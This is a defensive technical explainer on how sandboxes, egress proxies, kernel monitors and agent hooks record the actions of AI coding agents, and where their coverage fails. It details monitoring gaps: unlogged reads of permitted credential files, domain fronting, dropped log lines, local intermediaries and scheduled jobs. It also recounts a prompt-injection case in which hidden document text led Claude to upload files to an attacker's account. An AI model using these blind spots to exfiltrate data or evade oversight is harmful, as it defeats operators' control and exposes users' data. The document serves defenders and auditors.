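Claude Code uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap for its sandbox. Under both, a command runs on the machine's ordinary kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles file access and network connections. Child processes inherit the sandbox's limits, which therefore also apply to Make, the build script and anything the script starts.

On macOS, Seatbelt reports refused accesses to the system log. On Linux, bubblewrap gives the command its own view of the file system, in which a forbidden file doesn't appear to exist. vx runs tasks inside Anthropic's sandbox package, and its *src/exec/sandbox-runtime.ts* describes the effect of this difference. On macOS, vx collects the refusals and fails the task if it finds any. On Linux it has no list of refusals, so a task that ignores the "file not found" error continues, and the attempted access isn't recorded.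 The developers plan to trace system calls to close this gap.

A log of refusals also omits everything the rules permit. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the default rules permit reads of `~/.aws/credentials`, the file at stake in the company's phishing exercise. If the altered script read that file, even the macOS log would have no entry for it.

The sandbox is off by default and, when on, covers only shell commands. Claude's file tools, MCP servers and command hooks run outside it. A sandbox rule that stops a shell command from reading a file therefore doesn't stop Claude's Read tool, which follows separate permission rules. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless an operator has configured this to be an error.

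A command that fails in the sandbox can also run again outside it. When the sandbox blocks a connection, Claude Code names the host in the command's result, and the model may propose the command again with a parameter that turns the sandbox off. In the ordinary interactive mode the user has to approve this, but Anthropic warns that a rule that already allows the command also allows the retry. If a developer has allowed all `make` commands, for example, `make test` can rerun unsandboxed without further approval. Operators can disable the retry.

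Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands inside it can run without approval. The figure measures interruptions, not security, and nobody reads the commands that run without a prompt. For `make test` this matters little, since a careful reader would have approved the command anyway. Having fewer prompts is worth the lost review if the sandbox either protects the credentials file or stops its contents from leaving.

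### gVisor and virtual machines

gVisor places a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the code and the machine's real kernel. The code's system calls (requests to open a file, start a process or make a connection) go to gVisor, which handles most of them itself. Anthropic runs code for claude.ai this way on its own servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. An operator can have gVisor report system calls to a program outside the container, and code inside would have to break out of gVisor to change what that program has stored.

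A host computer can record when a virtual machine starts, how it uses shared folders and what network traffic it sends, but the host has no ordinary list of the processes inside. Monitoring software inside the virtual machine can provide that list, but code that gains full control there can alter both the software and its log. Anthropic describes six main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork's virtual machine. It enforces only two of them outside the virtual machine's kernel, and those two would still work if an agent gained full control inside.

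The main argument for a separate kernel is that a bug in a shared one can defeat every protection that depends on it. Red Hat (2026) gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker corrupt kernel memory. In July, the parts of NVIDIA's OpenShell that enforced its policy shared a kernel with the agent's workload, so such an attack could have corrupted them too. Red Hat, which sells a product based on Kata Containers, recommends Kata because it gives each group of containers its own small virtual machine, but the argument doesn't depend on the vendor.

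### The egress proxy

An egress proxy handles the network traffic that leaves a sandbox. Claude Code's proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks the hostname each command tries to reach. A request for a new host normally prompts the user. The user could easily misread that prompt during a test run, because many test suites download packages.

The built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can record the host and whether it allowed the connection, but not the content of an encrypted request. Some code may get past the check with domain fronting, where it asks the proxy for an allowed host and then requests a different site on the same hosting service inside the encrypted connection. Anthropic lets organisations substitute their own proxy, which can decrypt and log every request. That log would need careful protection because it could contain passwords and customer data.

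A proxy can only check traffic that reaches it. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug that could leave the network open under the strictest policy, one that allowed no domains. Traffic then went around the proxy, so it presumably would not have appeared in the proxy's log. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug.

| Boundary | What it can record | Who writes the record | Can code inside alter it? |
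|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | Refused accesses | macOS | Not while the sandbox holds |
| bubblewrap | Almost nothing itself; a host monitor can add processes, files and connections | The host monitor | Not while the sandbox holds |
| gVisor | System calls | gVisor, through a program outside the container | Only after breaking out of gVisor |
| Virtual machine, seen from the host | Starts and stops, shared folders, network traffic | The host | Only after breaking out |
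| Virtual machine, seen from inside | Processes, files, connections | Software inside | Yes, with full control of the virtual machine |
| Egress proxy | Host and decision; whole requests if it decrypts them | The proxy | Not if the proxy is outside the sandbox |

### The sandbox's record of "make test"

Suppose the operator of a Linux machine adds a monitor that records process starts and file reads, for example with eBPF, which runs small, verified programs in the kernel. Claude Code's default file rules apply, and the egress proxy refuses connections to unlisted hosts. The table below shows what the monitor and the proxy might record for the same `make test` action. Its values are invented, and it leaves out the sandbox's own processes.

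| Time | Process and number | Parent | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:13 | bash (410) | harness (388) | start, `make test` | allowed |
| 10:02:13 | make (411) | bash (410) | start | allowed |
| 10:02:14 | build script (412) | make (411) | start | allowed |
| 10:02:14 | test runner (413) | build script (412) | start | allowed |
| 10:02:36 | cat (502) | build script (412) | open `/home/dev17/.aws/credentials` | allowed |
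| 10:02:37 | curl (503) | build script (412) | start | allowed |
| 10:02:37 | unknown | unknown | connect to `files.example.net:443` | denied |

The table includes the credentials file and the outside host, which are absent from the gateway and hook records. The parent column gives the process lineage, the tree of processes that the agent started directly or indirectly. It links `cat` back through the build script to `make test`. But the table doesn't contain the developer's request or the identifier `call_01`.

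The last entry comes from the proxy, which in this example doesn't receive the name of the program that opened the connection. An analyst would probably attribute the connection to `curl` because the times match, but that would be a guess if several programs were using the network in the same second.

The sandbox stopped the theft here only because the script tried to send the credentials immediately. An attacker could instead have the script copy them into a project file and wait for the developer to publish the project. The monitor would record a read and an ordinary write inside the workspace, and the credentials would leave later through a connection the developer intended.

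### How OpenShell handles a network request

OpenShell, the open-source sandbox software that NVIDIA pairs with Sentry, can attach a program's name to each connection. It does this through a supervisor, a program that checks requests against the operator's policy. According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the supervisor ran inside every sandbox workload in May 2026. NVIDIA had moved it outside the workload by November.

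A central server first sets up the agent's workload and a separate supervisor. NVIDIA calls this server the gateway, but it isn't a model gateway. A small launcher inside the workload waits for the supervisor to confirm that the boundary is in place, then starts the agent under an account without administrator rights. Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel, limits which files the agent can reach.

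When the altered script runs `curl`, the launcher intercepts the connection attempt. It identifies the calling program from information that the kernel provides, so `curl` can't pass as another program by giving a false path. The launcher sends the request over a private channel to the supervisor, which checks it against the policy. If the policy allows the connection, the supervisor adds any credentials permitted for that destination, opens the connection itself and relays the traffic. Otherwise, it rejects the request. A separate barrier blocks every other route out of the workload. Under Docker, a common system for running containers, the workload's container has no network.

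The supervisor can also enforce rules on individual requests in web traffic that it can inspect. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a GitHub policy allows reads but blocks a request to create a repository.

The agent receives only placeholders for credentials, so a build script that stole one could not use it elsewhere. But this protects only credentials that the operator has given to OpenShell. If a developer copies a real credentials file into the project folder, a script in the sandbox can read it like any other project file.

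NVIDIA designed these checks to fail closed. If the launcher loses contact with the supervisor, it freezes the agent. The agent can resume if the connection recovers in time. Otherwise, OpenShell ends the workload.

Moving the supervisor outside the workload partly answers Red Hat's objection. Under Docker, the supervisor has its own container, but containers on one machine normally share a kernel. A kernel bug could therefore still affect both the supervisor and the workload. OpenShell's virtual machine version runs the supervisor on the host, so the two use separate kernels.

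An agent can also ask for wider access. If an optional feature is on, some refusals include instructions to propose the narrowest rule that would let the agent continue. Before approval, a policy checker uses formal verification, a mathematical analysis of what a rule permits, to look for risky changes such as sending credentials to a new host. Any finding prevents automatic approval. The altered script needs only an ordinary connection to an unknown host, with no credentials from OpenShell, so operators should test whether a proposal for that connection also waits for a person to approve it.

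### What OpenShell writes down

As of November 2026, OpenShell records security events in version 1.8.0 of the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), an open standard that gives records from different security tools a common structure. In the short format from NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging*, the refused connection in the example might look like this:

`OCSF NET:OPEN [MED] DENIED /usr/bin/curl(503) -> files.example.net:443 [policy:- engine:opa] [reason:no matching policy]`

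The entry describes a medium-severity network connection that the supervisor refused. It gives the program and its process number, then the destination and the reason. The dash means no policy matched. A fuller JSON version, which operators have to enable, can also include the complete command line and identifiers for the sandbox and the event. NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export* has an example with all of these fields.

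The log has no matching entry for the read of the credentials file. OpenShell's file events cover only the setup of the Landlock rules and any paths it had to skip, so a successful read of a permitted file isn't logged. To record that part of the theft, an operator would have to add a separate monitor.

Process events are logged separately from network events. NVIDIA's *Accessing Logs* explains that the launcher writes process starts to the workload's container log, while the supervisor keeps its own files. An operator who collects only the supervisor's files will have a record of the refused connection but not of the process start.

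The agent can't alter the supervisor's files, because they are on a file system outside the workload. In April, an earlier version of *Accessing Logs* still told users they could read the log files inside the sandbox. The program names in the supervisor's records still come from the launcher, which is on the agent's side of the boundary, so an attacker who took control of the launcher could presumably report a false name.

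Records can also disappear without anyone editing them. The central server keeps the latest 2,000 lines for each sandbox in memory and loses them when it restarts or when someone deletes the sandbox. The supervisor starts a new log file of each type every day and keeps three of each, but under Docker those files are lost when its container stops. If the supervisor produces events faster than it can write them, it drops new lines instead of delaying its policy checks. OpenShell would freeze an agent that lost its supervisor, but would let the agent continue while the log lost entries. A script that generates many events could presumably exploit this, so operators need to copy the logs elsewhere promptly and watch for gaps.

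### Files stolen through an allowed address

An egress proxy can enforce its list of allowed hosts correctly and still let data out. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published by the security company PromptArmor two days after Cowork's preview release in January 2026, demonstrated this with a folder of confidential property documents.

The user in the demonstration connected the folder to Cowork and uploaded a Word document disguised as a skill for analysing such files. It contained instructions in tiny white text on a white background. When the user asked for an analysis, the instructions led Claude to run `curl` and upload the largest file it could find to Anthropic's own file storage service. The instructions included the attacker's API key, which identifies the account behind a request, so the file went to the attacker's Anthropic account. The file contained financial figures and partial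 social security numbers. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything.

PromptArmor ran this attack against Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In another test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 followed instructions in a malicious software guide and sent out customer records in the same way. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed. PromptArmor says Anthropic had acknowledged his report but not fixed the problem.

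The virtual machine blocked connections to almost every outside host but allowed `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork needs to function. The proxy let the request through because it was addressed to that host. It didn't check the API key, which determined whose account would receive the file. A log of hosts and decisions would have shown only another allowed connection to a service Cowork uses constantly.

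Anthropic used to think of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now describes it as a grant of capabilities. Permission to contact an address includes every function available there, even those the agent doesn't need. Allowing `api.anthropic.com` therefore also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account. Other large services have the same problem. A coding agent may need GitHub to download a library, but GitHub also lets people upload data to accounts they control. In November 2025, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code already warned that allowing broad domains such as `github.com` could let data escape.

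To fix Cowork, Anthropic added a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token for that virtual machine's session, so it rejects a request with the attacker's key even though the address is correct. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

Anthropic put the new proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a request that began in Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program. But code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to bypass the proxy, and the outer check on the destination would still accept the traffic. If a product doesn't need file uploads, an outer proxy that can read requests could provide a second barrier by blocking all uploads.

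Anthropic says that its hypervisors (the programs that run virtual machines) and gVisor have been dependable, but that the allowlist proxy it built itself failed.

### Why endpoint software couldn't inspect Cowork

Endpoint detection software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. It gets much of its information from the host computer's kernel. When an agent runs under Seatbelt or bubblewrap, its commands run on that kernel, so the software can observe Make, the build script and `curl` as ordinary processes.

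In Cowork's virtual machine, the same commands use a different kernel from the host's and appear in a different process table. Because of this stronger isolation, endpoint software on the host can monitor only the hypervisor process, which looks much the same whether Claude is editing a spreadsheet or uploading one to an unknown recipient.

The event logs that administrators can fetch from Cowork only partly make up for this. If a company fetched them hourly, its analysts might not learn about a theft until almost an hour after it happened. That could be soon enough to replace a stolen password, but it would be too late to stop the theft of a file.

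Cowork's harness now runs on the host as an ordinary process. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because they were harder to audit inside the sandbox. Those servers are now easier to monitor but less isolated, because they run like any other software the user has installed.

A company could try to regain visibility by installing monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but an attacker with full control of the machine could disable it. The software could instead run outside and inspect the virtual machine's memory, as DOCA Argus does in NVIDIA's Sentry. There it would be harder to tamper with, but it would have to reconstruct processes and files from raw data.

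How much the lost visibility matters depends on what the virtual machine contains. Cowork keeps credentials in the host's protected store and gives the virtual machine access only to the user's chosen workspace and Claude's settings folder. An altered build script would find no cloud credentials there unless the user had put some in the workspace. But the agent needs to read confidential documents to do its work, and the company's endpoint software can't detect which ones it opens.

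## Which actions reach which observation point

Every observation point records only what passes through it, so it can miss actions entirely. Endpoint software, for example, misses actions inside Cowork's virtual machine. An operator therefore needs to know how many of an agent's actions a control covers, as well as how well it judges them. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) present a framework for measuring this coverage. It lists the routes by which an agent can act, predicts which ones a control covers, and compares the control's log with what the operating system recorded.

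### Fifteen action paths

An action path is a route from an agent's decision to its effect. Toyoda and colleagues list 15, numbered P1 to P15.

Two paths stay inside the harness process. An in-process tool (P1) changes only the harness's memory. In a direct operation (P2), the harness's own code accesses a file or the network without starting another program.

When the harness does start another program, that program is either a subprocess (P3), which finishes before the tool call returns, or a background process (P12), which keeps running afterwards. Either can open a direct network connection (P4) or contact a local intermediary (P5), such as a database on the same machine, which acts for the agent or passes the request on.

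The harness can call a tool server over HTTP (P6), through pipes to a local child process (P7) or over another local channel (P8). In a wrapped call (P9), a tool inside the harness calls a tool server. The harness can also delegate work to a sub-agent (P10) or hand a job to a scheduler or container service, which runs it separately (P11).

The last three paths don't involve an ordinary tool call. Some harnesses act directly on the model's text (P13), as the coding assistant Aider does when it extracts file edits from a reply. A harness can send a tool server requests other than tool calls, such as a request to read a document (P14), and a tool server can send a request back to the harness (P15).

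The researchers developed this list in discussion with two AI models, which proposed paths and reviewed each other's proposals. The list is useful, but they don't prove it is complete. Server tools such as Anthropic's web search don't clearly fit any of the 15 paths.

One action can use several paths. In the running example, `make test` starts as a subprocess, and the altered script then opens a direct network connection.

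### Eight placements for a control

Toyoda and colleagues compare these paths using eight placements, T0 to T7. T0 has no control. T1 puts a tool gateway in front of HTTP tool servers. T2 adds forced egress, a network setup that blocks every other outgoing connection. T3 also routes local tool servers through the gateway.

The next three placements are inside the harness. T4 uses the harness's own permission system, T5 combines that with a tool gateway, and T6 runs a policy engine at dispatch. Agent hooks belong in this group because they also run at dispatch. T7 is a control in the operating system's kernel.

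A path is "checked" if it crosses the control's enforcement point. It is "prevented" if something outside the control's policy, such as a network filter, blocks it, and "bypassed" if neither happens. Some results depend on how the operator has connected the parts.

The table gives the predicted outcomes, with a dash for "bypassed". It omits T0, where every path is bypassed, and combines T4 to T6, which have identical results. The last column lists what a model gateway would receive. This column is derived from the gateway's position, not taken from guardscope, and has not been tested.

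| Path | T1: tool gateway | T2: with forced egress | T3: with local tool servers | T4–T6: harness | T7: kernel | Model gateway (separate derivation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 In-process tool | – | – | – | checked | – | proposal |
| P2 Direct operation | – | – | – | – | checked | proposal, if the model made one |
| P3 Subprocess | – | – | – | checked | checked | command text |
| P4 Direct connection | – | prevented | prevented | – | checked | only what the command text mentions |
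| P5 Local intermediary | – | – | – | – | checked | only what the command text mentions |
| P6 HTTP tool server | checked | checked | checked | checked | checked | proposal |
| P7 Tool server over pipes | – | – | checked | checked | checked | proposal |
| P8 Tool server over another local channel | – | – | checked | checked | checked | proposal |
| P9 Wrapped call | depends | depends | depends | – | checked | outer call only |
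| P10 Sub-agent | depends | depends | depends | depends | checked | delegation; later calls if they use the same gateway |
| P11 Scheduled job | – | – | – | – | depends | submission only |
| P12 Background process | – | – | – | – | checked | starting command only |
| P13 Model text used directly | – | depends | depends | – | checked | the text |
| P14 Other request to a tool server | depends | depends | depends | – | checked | – |
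| P15 Request from a tool server | – | – | – | – | checked | only if it leads to a model request |

All of guardscope's gateways are tool gateways. It puts proxies that carry only model traffic under T0, together with harnesses that have no control. This classification undervalues the model gateway for recording, because the model gateway receives the proposal for most dispatched calls, whether the tool server is remote or local. But "proposal" in the last column doesn't mean the call was checked, so that column can't be added to the others.

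An action can also count as "checked" even if it was not visible to the hook. Under guardscope's definitions, the check on a command covers everything its subprocesses do before the command returns. In the `make test` example, the read of the credentials file would therefore count as checked in the harness column, although the hook received only the words `make test`. The same script's network connection would count as bypassed, because direct connections have their own row.

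Some of the table's entries look too pessimistic. T5 contains the same tool gateway as T1, yet the table marks wrapped calls and other protocol requests as "depends" in T1 and as bypassed in T5. Adding a permission system shouldn't remove the gateway's coverage. Forced egress should also stop a background process from connecting to an outside host, at least if that process stays inside the restricted network. Toyoda and colleagues allow for this when a harness acts on the model's text, but not for background processes.

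### The five paths that only the kernel covers

Five rows have no "checked", "prevented" or "depends" in any column before the kernel column. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that no combination of placements above the kernel would check the paths in those rows.

A direct operation never leaves the harness process, so no gateway receives it. If the harness doesn't pass it through dispatch, the permission system doesn't receive it either. But guardscope's example is Claude Code's Read, Write and Edit tools, which do pass through dispatch. Anthropic lists all three as tools a PreToolUse hook can match, and the hook receives the file's path before the operation. The row is right for code that skips dispatch, but hooks can receive Claude Code's ordinary file reads.

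An agent's message to a local intermediary stays on the machine, so it doesn't cross the gateway or the egress filter. The hook can also miss it, because the program that sends it may start long after the hook has approved a command. If the intermediary then sends data to the internet, the connection belongs to the intermediary rather than to the program that sent the message.

The hook can record the command that submits a scheduled job. The scheduler runs the job later, outside the harness's process tree and without another dispatch. Even the kernel column is marked "depends" because a kernel control must monitor the eventual process and attribute it to the agent. A background process is easier to track from the kernel because the harness started it, but its later operations don't trigger a new hook. Some kernel systems use labels to track such delayed effects.

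A request from a tool server travels in the opposite direction to a tool call. In older versions of MCP, a server could request that the harness query the model (sampling) or ask the user a question (elicitation). A gateway that checked only tool calls would let these requests through without deciding whether to allow them.

The July 2026 version of MCP has since replaced these requests with a reply marked "input_required". The client then repeats its original call with the answers attached, so for an HTTP server both the reply and the repeated call pass through the tool gateway. A server may ask for something only while it is processing a request from the client (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the MCP Python library, a tool that tries the old sampling method in a new session gets an error. Sampling is deprecated but will keep working for at least a year from the release, so operators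 with older connections still have the gap that guardscope describes.

Claude Code also has hooks that can record part of such an exchange. Anthropic lists a notification event for when an answer to an elicitation goes back to the server. This event gives the operator a record but doesn't check the request.

### How guardscope checks a log against the kernel

A control's log can't contain the actions that the control missed. To find those, guardscope runs a fixed set of 15 actions, so what should happen is known in advance. A script replays them through a real harness without a language model, which keeps every run the same.

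Before the measurement, the runner attempts an action that the loaded policy must refuse. It continues only after the control has refused the action and the refusal has appeared in the collected log. Without this test, a gateway that had started but wasn't yet enforcing its policy would produce a run full of false bypasses.

The control then writes one record for each decision. Tool calls carry an identifier in the MCP message or in an HTTP header, and the control copies it into its record. These identifiers aren't in the control's configuration, so guardscope can detect an invented one. Tracee, an eBPF sensor on the same host, records the kernel events.

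After the run, guardscope compares the two logs:

- If the control recorded that it allowed an action and the kernel recorded the effect, the outcome is "checked and allowed".
- If the control recorded a denial, guardscope searches the kernel log for the effect anyway. It accepts the denial only if the effect is absent.
- If the kernel recorded the effect but the control has no decision, the action was bypassed.

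A direct file write or network connection carries no identifier, so guardscope recognises it by its target, which the test setup fixes in advance. If an unmatched event is of a kind the control should have inspected, guardscope also reports it as a finding. It marks cases it can't resolve as "indeterminate".

This method gives strong evidence on a test machine but weaker evidence on a developer's laptop, where nobody has a list of expected actions and several programs may open the same file. Tracee's records also lack message content and include processes unrelated to the agent.

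### What the runs measured

The 15 actions were seven tool calls, two direct network actions and six other actions that wrote files, started processes or accessed credentials. Toyoda and colleagues ran every placement with the agent harness Pi. They used Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as the tool gateway, Pi's own controls inside the harness, and ActPlane in the kernel.

| Placement | Tool calls over HTTP | Tool calls over pipes | Two direct network actions | Six other actions |
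|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: tool gateway | checked | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed |
| T2: with forced egress | checked | bypassed | prevented | bypassed |
| T3: with local tool servers | checked | checked | prevented | bypassed |
| T4–T6: harness | checked | checked | bypassed | bypassed |
| T7: ActPlane in the kernel | bypassed | bypassed | one checked, one bypassed | checked |

As predicted, the harness controls checked all seven tool calls and missed the other eight actions. The T1 counts were the same on OpenClaw, a second harness, so the result doesn't seem to depend on how Pi handles tools.

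ActPlane produced almost the reverse result. It checked seven actions, allowing six and denying one. It missed all seven tool calls and one network action, a packet sent over UDP, a protocol that doesn't need a connection.

ActPlane checked only 7 of the 15 actions, although the kernel column has "checked" for all four paths that the workload uses. Toyoda and colleagues still describe the run as confirming their predictions, but they treat the kernel column as an upper limit on what a control in that position could check. The actions it checks in practice depend on its hooks, which are the points in the kernel where it attaches its checks and are unrelated to agent hooks. The missed UDP packet was a documented gap in ActPlane's hooks, and another kernel control might cover it. A vendor's statement that its product "runs in the kernel" therefore does not establish which actions the product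 checks.

ActPlane also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions that the researchers tried, so they had to use one fixed kernel version for this run.

The workload used only four of the 15 paths: direct operations, direct connections, tool calls over HTTP, and tool calls over pipes. The other 11 rows, including every "depends", are based on analysis. They include the subprocess path that `make test` takes, which guardscope did not test even though coding agents use it constantly. The workload did start processes, but the harness controls missed them, apparently because the harness code started them directly instead of dispatching a shell call.

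guardscope also doesn't measure whether a control makes good decisions. A gateway that allowed every call would score the same as a careful one, as long as it recorded a decision each time.

Toyoda and colleagues also classified dozens of deployed systems and found that most were placed where coverage is narrow. ActPlane was the only kernel control they found that evaluates actions against a policy. The other kernel entry, a group of isolation platforms, prevents actions without evaluating them. Most of the classifications are based on source code and documentation rather than on running the systems, so they are better evidence of where vendors place their products than of what those products catch.

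### ActPlane and indirect execution

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for enforcing rules whose violations may not show in an agent's tool calls. For example, a project may require tests before every commit (the step that saves a set of changes to a Git repository). A hook can look for `git commit` in the proposed command, but it won't find those words if the agent runs a script that makes the commit in a subprocess.

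ActPlane lets an agent write such a rule in a small language. The rule can forbid `git commit` unless `go test`, which runs a project's tests, has succeeded since the source code last changed. ActPlane turns the rule into data for an eBPF program in the kernel. When any process started by the agent runs `git commit`, the program checks whether the condition holds. Depending on the rule, it can block the operation, kill the process afterwards or notify the agent. An agent can add rules for itself but can't weaken those that a higher authority loaded before the agent started.

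To test the system, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from 15 real projects. For each rule, a coding agent generated two traces (recorded sequences of actions) that obeyed the rule and three that broke it. One breach was a direct tool call, another used a script the agent had written earlier, and the third was hidden in a file behind a harmless-looking command, like the theft in `make test`.

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 breaches. Three systems that checked tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. One asked a language model about each call, another matched text patterns, and the third tracked the flow of data between tools. All three did about as well as ActPlane on direct breaches but detected almost none of the hidden ones. The forbidden operation in a hidden breach didn't appear in the tool calls they checked, so better patterns or a better judge would not have closed that gap.

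The overall percentages depend on the mix of traces. The researchers chose to make a third of the breaches hidden, and the benchmark doesn't show how often real agents break rules this way. The same team built the benchmark and the system. The near-zero result on hidden breaches is more informative than the average because it follows from where the controls sit and would probably hold for other controls in the same place.

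ActPlane also misses some indirect actions. A rule against the program `git` doesn't apply to a different program that does the same work, although that program's file writes and connections remain visible. In a separate safety test, some unsafe actions succeeded despite a matching rule because the agent made the change inside a service in another container, for example by uploading a file to a file server or editing a database. ActPlane's hooks didn't cover the route to those changes.

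A kernel control can't enforce every rule. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 rules in instruction files from 64 projects and estimate that 45% can be enforced from operating system events. Another 38% require inspecting file contents, and 17% concern matters such as reasoning or writing style.

### Coverage of the three points together

In guardscope's workload, the harness controls checked the seven tool calls and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions, so their logs together would cover 14 of the 15 actions. Forced egress prevented two network actions, including the remaining one, the UDP packet. Nobody ran all three together, but the separate results suggest that they would have covered the whole workload.

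The model gateway, agent hooks and the sandbox record different parts of what an agent does. The sandbox here includes a kernel monitor and an egress proxy. An in-process tool call that changes only memory appears at the gateway and in the hook, but not in the kernel monitor. If the harness extracts a file edit from the model's text, the edit appears at the gateway as text and in the kernel monitor as a write, but doesn't trigger a hook on tool calls. If a background process reads a file an hour after the command that started it returned, only the sandbox can record the read.

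Coverage in this sense doesn't guarantee a useful record. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a defence that stops system calls until a policy or a language model has approved them. A system call for a network connection contains only a numeric address and a port, so installing a package and stealing a credential can look the same. To decide what to block, AgentBouncer therefore also uses information from two other places. It forces outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests and supplies their URL, method and content, and it gets the user's task, the tool call and the model's stated reason for the call from the harness.

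AgentBouncer allows all connections that stay on the machine, on the grounds that they can't carry data out. The exception to this reasoning is guardscope's local intermediary. If a program outside AgentBouncer's supervision accepts a local connection and forwards the data, AgentBouncer allows the first connection and never examines the second.

Other actions also escape all three points because the part that matters happens beyond them. If an agent can reach the machine's container service, it can ask that service to start a container outside the sandbox. The gateway and hook may record the request if it was in the command text, but the sandbox doesn't restrict the new container, and a monitor that follows only the agent's own processes won't attribute the container to the agent.

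A remote tool server presents the same difficulty on another organisation's computer. The gateway and hook record that the agent asked the server to update a customer's account, and the egress proxy records a connection, but none of them records what the server changed. The system that holds the account logs the change. Kovrr's *Inside the Tool Call, and Who Can See It* (2026) describes such logs as independent and complete for that system, but lacking the chain of events that led to the request.

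## Joining the records by a shared identifier

Correlation means deciding which records from different observation points describe the same action. It is easiest when two records contain the same identifier, because the match doesn't depend on clocks or on a guess about which program was responsible. No single identifier appears at the gateway, in the hook and at the sandbox, so an operator has to chain several together.

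### The identifiers and who assigns them

| Identifier | Assigned by | At the gateway | In the hook | At the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | harness | if the harness sends it | yes | no |
| Model request | provider, with a second identifier from the harness | yes | only through the transcript | no |
| Tool call | provider, in the model's reply | yes | yes | no |
| Trace and span | harness, or the program that started it | if the harness sends it | in the harness's own telemetry | in a command's environment |
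| Process | kernel | no | no | yes |
| Container | container software | no | no | yes |
| Network token | whoever sets up the sandbox | no | no | at the egress proxy |

A session identifier only narrows the search, because a session can contain hundreds of calls. It also doesn't correspond to a single process. In Claude Code, `/clear` starts a new session in the same process, and resuming a session keeps the old identifier in a new process. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the reference for Claude Code's telemetry, describes a prompt identifier that groups every model request and tool result that follows from one user message.

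The provider returns an identifier with its reply to each model request. If the connection times out, there may be no reply, so Claude Code also generates its own identifier for each attempt.

The tool-call identifier is the best link between the gateway and the hook. The model's reply contains it, and Anthropic passes the same value to hooks and writes it to the harness's telemetry. An operator loses this link if the hook script doesn't save the identifier. Elastic's sample record has top-level fields for the session, user, host and command, but none for the call, trace or process, and its timestamp is precise only to the second. If an agent ran `npm test` twice in one session, an analyst would have to look for a call identifier in the original payload, which Elastic also keeps.

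Some vendors recommend joining on the agent's identity instead. OpenZiti's *You Can't Govern What You Can't See* proposes replacing shared API keys with a cryptographic key for each agent instance, and using that one identity at the model gateway, at the tool gateway and in sessions between agents. This shows which agent made a request, but all of an agent's calls carry the same identity. In OpenZiti's example, the platform team still orders the model request and the tool call by time.

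### The trace context header

Software engineers faced a similar problem long before agents, once a single click on a website could involve dozens of separate services. They record each piece of work across several programs as a trace, which is made up of timed steps called spans. Each program passes the identifiers of the trace and its current span to the next program.

W3C's *Trace Context* standardises how programs pass this on over HTTP. It defines a header called `traceparent`, with this example:

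`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

HexDocs' *Otel.Propagator.TextMap.TraceContext*, the documentation of one implementation, gives the layout of the `traceparent` header. The first two digits are the version. The next 32 identify the trace, and the following 16 identify the calling span; neither identifier may be all zeros. The last two digits hold flags, one of which indicates whether the caller may have recorded the trace. A second header, `tracestate`, carries vendor-specific data.

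Suppose program A sends this header with a request to program B. B creates a new span with its own identifier, keeps the trace identifier, and records `b7ad6b7169203331` as the new span's parent. Anyone who later collects spans from both programs can rebuild the tree. But the header has no signature, so B can't check whether A invented the values or copied them.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

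The header links spans but doesn't determine what they contain. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting telemetry, publishes conventions for naming spans and their attributes. In its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the operation `invoke_agent` describes an agent run, `chat` describes a model request and `execute_tool` describes a tool execution. The attributes include `gen_ai.conversation.id`, which identifies the conversation, and `gen_ai.response.id`, which identifies the model's reply.

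The parts of this system differ in maturity. The W3C header is a Recommendation, the final stage of the consortium's standards process. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers*, a release candidate, covers the case where one program starts another on the same machine and has no HTTP request to attach a header to. The conventions for generative AI are still marked "Development". Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release there by 21 August.

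Conventions with that status can change between versions, and Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the attribute for the model provider, and version 1.41 made the tool's name a required part of the `execute_tool` span's name. OpenTelemetry asks software that already used version 1.36 or earlier to keep its old names by default and offer the new ones as an option, so two agents in one company can use different names for the same thing. Claude Code writes the tool-call identifier twice, as `tool_use_id` and as `gen_ai.tool.call.id`. Before joining records, an operator would do well to copy the identifier from either field into one with a fixed name that the operator chooses.

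### From the model's reply to the hook

In the `make test` example, `call_01` already links the gateway's record to the hook's without any tracing.

Claude Code has a beta tracing feature, off by default, that creates a span for each model request and each tool call. Each tool-call span has one child span for the wait for permission and another for the execution. The child spans divide the 26 seconds in the gateway's log into the time the user took to approve the command and the time the command ran.

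The harness can also send `traceparent` with each model request. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does this by default only when it connects directly to Anthropic's API, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise. The same default applies to passing the trace context to shell commands, so a company that points Claude Code at its own model gateway needs to set `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1` to enable both. A transparent proxy such as NVIDIA's Sentry doesn't require a new address in the harness's settings, so using one presumably wouldn't disable either.

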